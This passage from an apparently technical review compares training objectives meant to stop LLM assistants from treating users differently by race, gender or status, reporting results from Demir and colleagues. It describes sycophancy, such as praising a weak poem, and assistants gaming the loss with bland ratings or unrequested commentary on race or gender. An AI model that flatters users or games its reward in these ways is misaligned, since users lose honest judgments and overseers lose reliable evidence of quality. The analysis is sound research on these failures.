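where $\bar{D}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $q_t$ and $q'_t$, averaged over the words of each response and then over responses. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. This objective penalises harmless differences such as a pronoun, yet misses important ones. In one example, two users ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. The trained assistant told the white user that race had no bearing on the matter, and sent the black user to Black-led banks, charities and churches. The average divergence between the next-word predictions was only 0.005, while the same kind of measure on the finished responses was about fifty times as large. One likely reason is that the comparison always uses the same preceding text. Once the words "Black-owned" are in the response, both prompts may predict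 much the same continuation, so the rest of the passage adds little to the loss.

Reward Symmetrization compares rewards. It scores each response under both prompts, after swapping the demographic words, and takes the average:

$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\big]$$

Averaging rewards across prompts takes some credit away from a response that scores well only under its own prompt. But in an example from Demir and colleagues, a response with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, while one with rewards of 5 and 5 averages 5. Training still favours the first, even though its reward depends heavily on who is asking.

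Averaging rewards across user identities could spread flattery from one user to another. Suppose a reward model scores praise of a weak poem 2.0 points higher than criticism when the user is a professor, but 0.5 points lower when the user is a student. After averaging, praise scores 0.75 points higher for both, so training would push the assistant towards praising the poem whoever submits it. The student would no longer get the honest criticism that the original reward favoured.

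Penalizing the difference between the two rewards does not work, because rewards under the two prompts have no common scale. Adding 5 to every reward under the second prompt does not change how the reward model ranks responses, but the pairs become (10, 7) and (5, 10), and the second response now has the larger difference. The averages become 8.5 and 7.5, which preserves their order and the gap between them.

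In the experiments, Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone and substance. It also led the assistant to add whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not discourage it.

Reward Expectation Matching looks at groups of responses. It penalises the difference between the average reward $\mu$ of responses to $x$ and the average $\mu'$ of responses to $x'$:

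$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2$$

This method adjusts each response's reward in proportion to both the difference between the two groups' averages and the response's distance from the other responses in its group. With a weight of 0.1 and a difference of 2 between the averages, a response that scores one point above the others in its group loses 0.2 if its group has the higher average and gains 0.2 if its group has the lower one.

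The lack of a common scale is a problem for this objective too. Even if the responses to both prompts were equally good, Skywork-Reward-V2's constant preference for white and male prompts would produce a difference in reward, and the objective would train the assistant to answer one group worse or the other better until the average rewards were equal.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes that problem by making each comparison under a single prompt:

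$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Under the woman's prompt, this approach compares the responses written for her with the responses written for the man, after rewording his to refer to a woman. It then does the same under the man's prompt. Both sides of each comparison use the same prompt, so anything that prompt adds to all rewards cancels out.

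### Slower growth, no prevention

Models trained with the four objectives earned about the same reward as those trained with ordinary GRPO on held-out prompts that mention no person, and the LLM judges rated them higher for consistent treatment. The transformed version was rated highest. Most of its remaining failures were disclaimers and unrequested remarks about race or gender, and few changed the substance of the advice. Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but clearly worse in free text, so a developer who relied on short-answer tests would have overrated it.

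None of the objectives prevented the bias from growing. Demir and colleagues conclude that each one slows the growth that ordinary GRPO causes but does not restore the model's original even-handedness. After training with the transformed objective, each group's own responses still scored between 0.41 and 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than reworded responses written for the other group. The objective penalises this gap, which was smaller than under ordinary GRPO.

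Doubling the correction's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 further reduced the difference between groups in yes-or-no decisions, but it also lowered the general reward, the accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the judges' scores.

In their mixed training run, Demir and colleagues applied the correction only to requests whose answers should not depend on race or gender. The judges' marks for requests whose answers should depend on them stayed close to their starting level, while they fell under ordinary GRPO. But the difference in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did without the correction. The model trained with the correction also gave fewer right answers than the ordinary GRPO model on questions that call for different treatment. It may have learned to ignore race and gender in some cases where they mattered.

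### The same verdict, right or wrong

A method that gives every user the same verdict can still give the wrong one. For the weak poem in the original worked example, praise earns 0.5 more reward than criticism when the user is the professor and 0.5 less when the user is the student. An assistant that praises the professor's copy and criticises the student's has a transformed matching loss of 0.25, because the two sets of comments differ by 0.5 under each prompt. The loss falls to zero if the assistant either criticises both copies or praises both. The total reward is also the same in both cases, since praising both users gains 0.5 from one and loses 0.5 from the other. If the reward model gives compliments even slightly more reward in general, the assistant will tell both users that a weak poem is good.

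The loss can also be zero when the verdicts differ. The objective compares only rewards, so if praise and criticism of a middling poem earn equal rewards for both users, an assistant could always praise the professor's poem and criticise the student's without penalty.

The other easy solution is for the assistant to give bland replies. An assistant that rates every text 3 out of 5 and says it has strengths and weaknesses has a framing gap of zero and treats every group alike. Counterfactual grading would not penalize it either, since the fresh reply would be just as bland.

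The other parts of the reward may discourage such answers, so a test has to show whether they do. Each of these studies checked that its correction had not damaged quality in some sense:

| Study | Check on quality | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether the reward model still picks the response that people preferred | How it scores comments on a user's work |
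| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Average score on RewardBench | Whether it can tell deserved agreement from flattery |
| Fein and colleagues | Correct answers against wrong ones, and RewardBench 2 | How it scores comments on a user's work |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 200 questions of general knowledge and 200 tests of following instructions | Whether ratings still separate good texts from weak ones |
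| Demir and colleagues | Reward on 725 prompts that mention no person | Whether verdicts are right, since the same reward model did the training |

The first three checks resemble a quality swap in that each compares a better text with a worse one. The corrected reward model still tends to choose the better one. But the texts being compared are responses, so none of the three checks shows that an assistant's verdict on a user's work would follow the work's merit.

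The missing test would be easiest to add to the rubric experiment, where assistants already rate poems, solutions and arguments. Gaebler and colleagues have released the prompts, responses and trained models. Readers who don't know the users' stated opinions could grade the same texts, and anyone could then calculate how closely each assistant's ratings follow those grades as the sycophancy penalty increases. If the framing gap shrinks and the ratings follow the grades as closely as before, the correction has worked. If the gap shrinks but the ratings cluster around one number, the assistant is harder to influence only because it has stopped judging the work.
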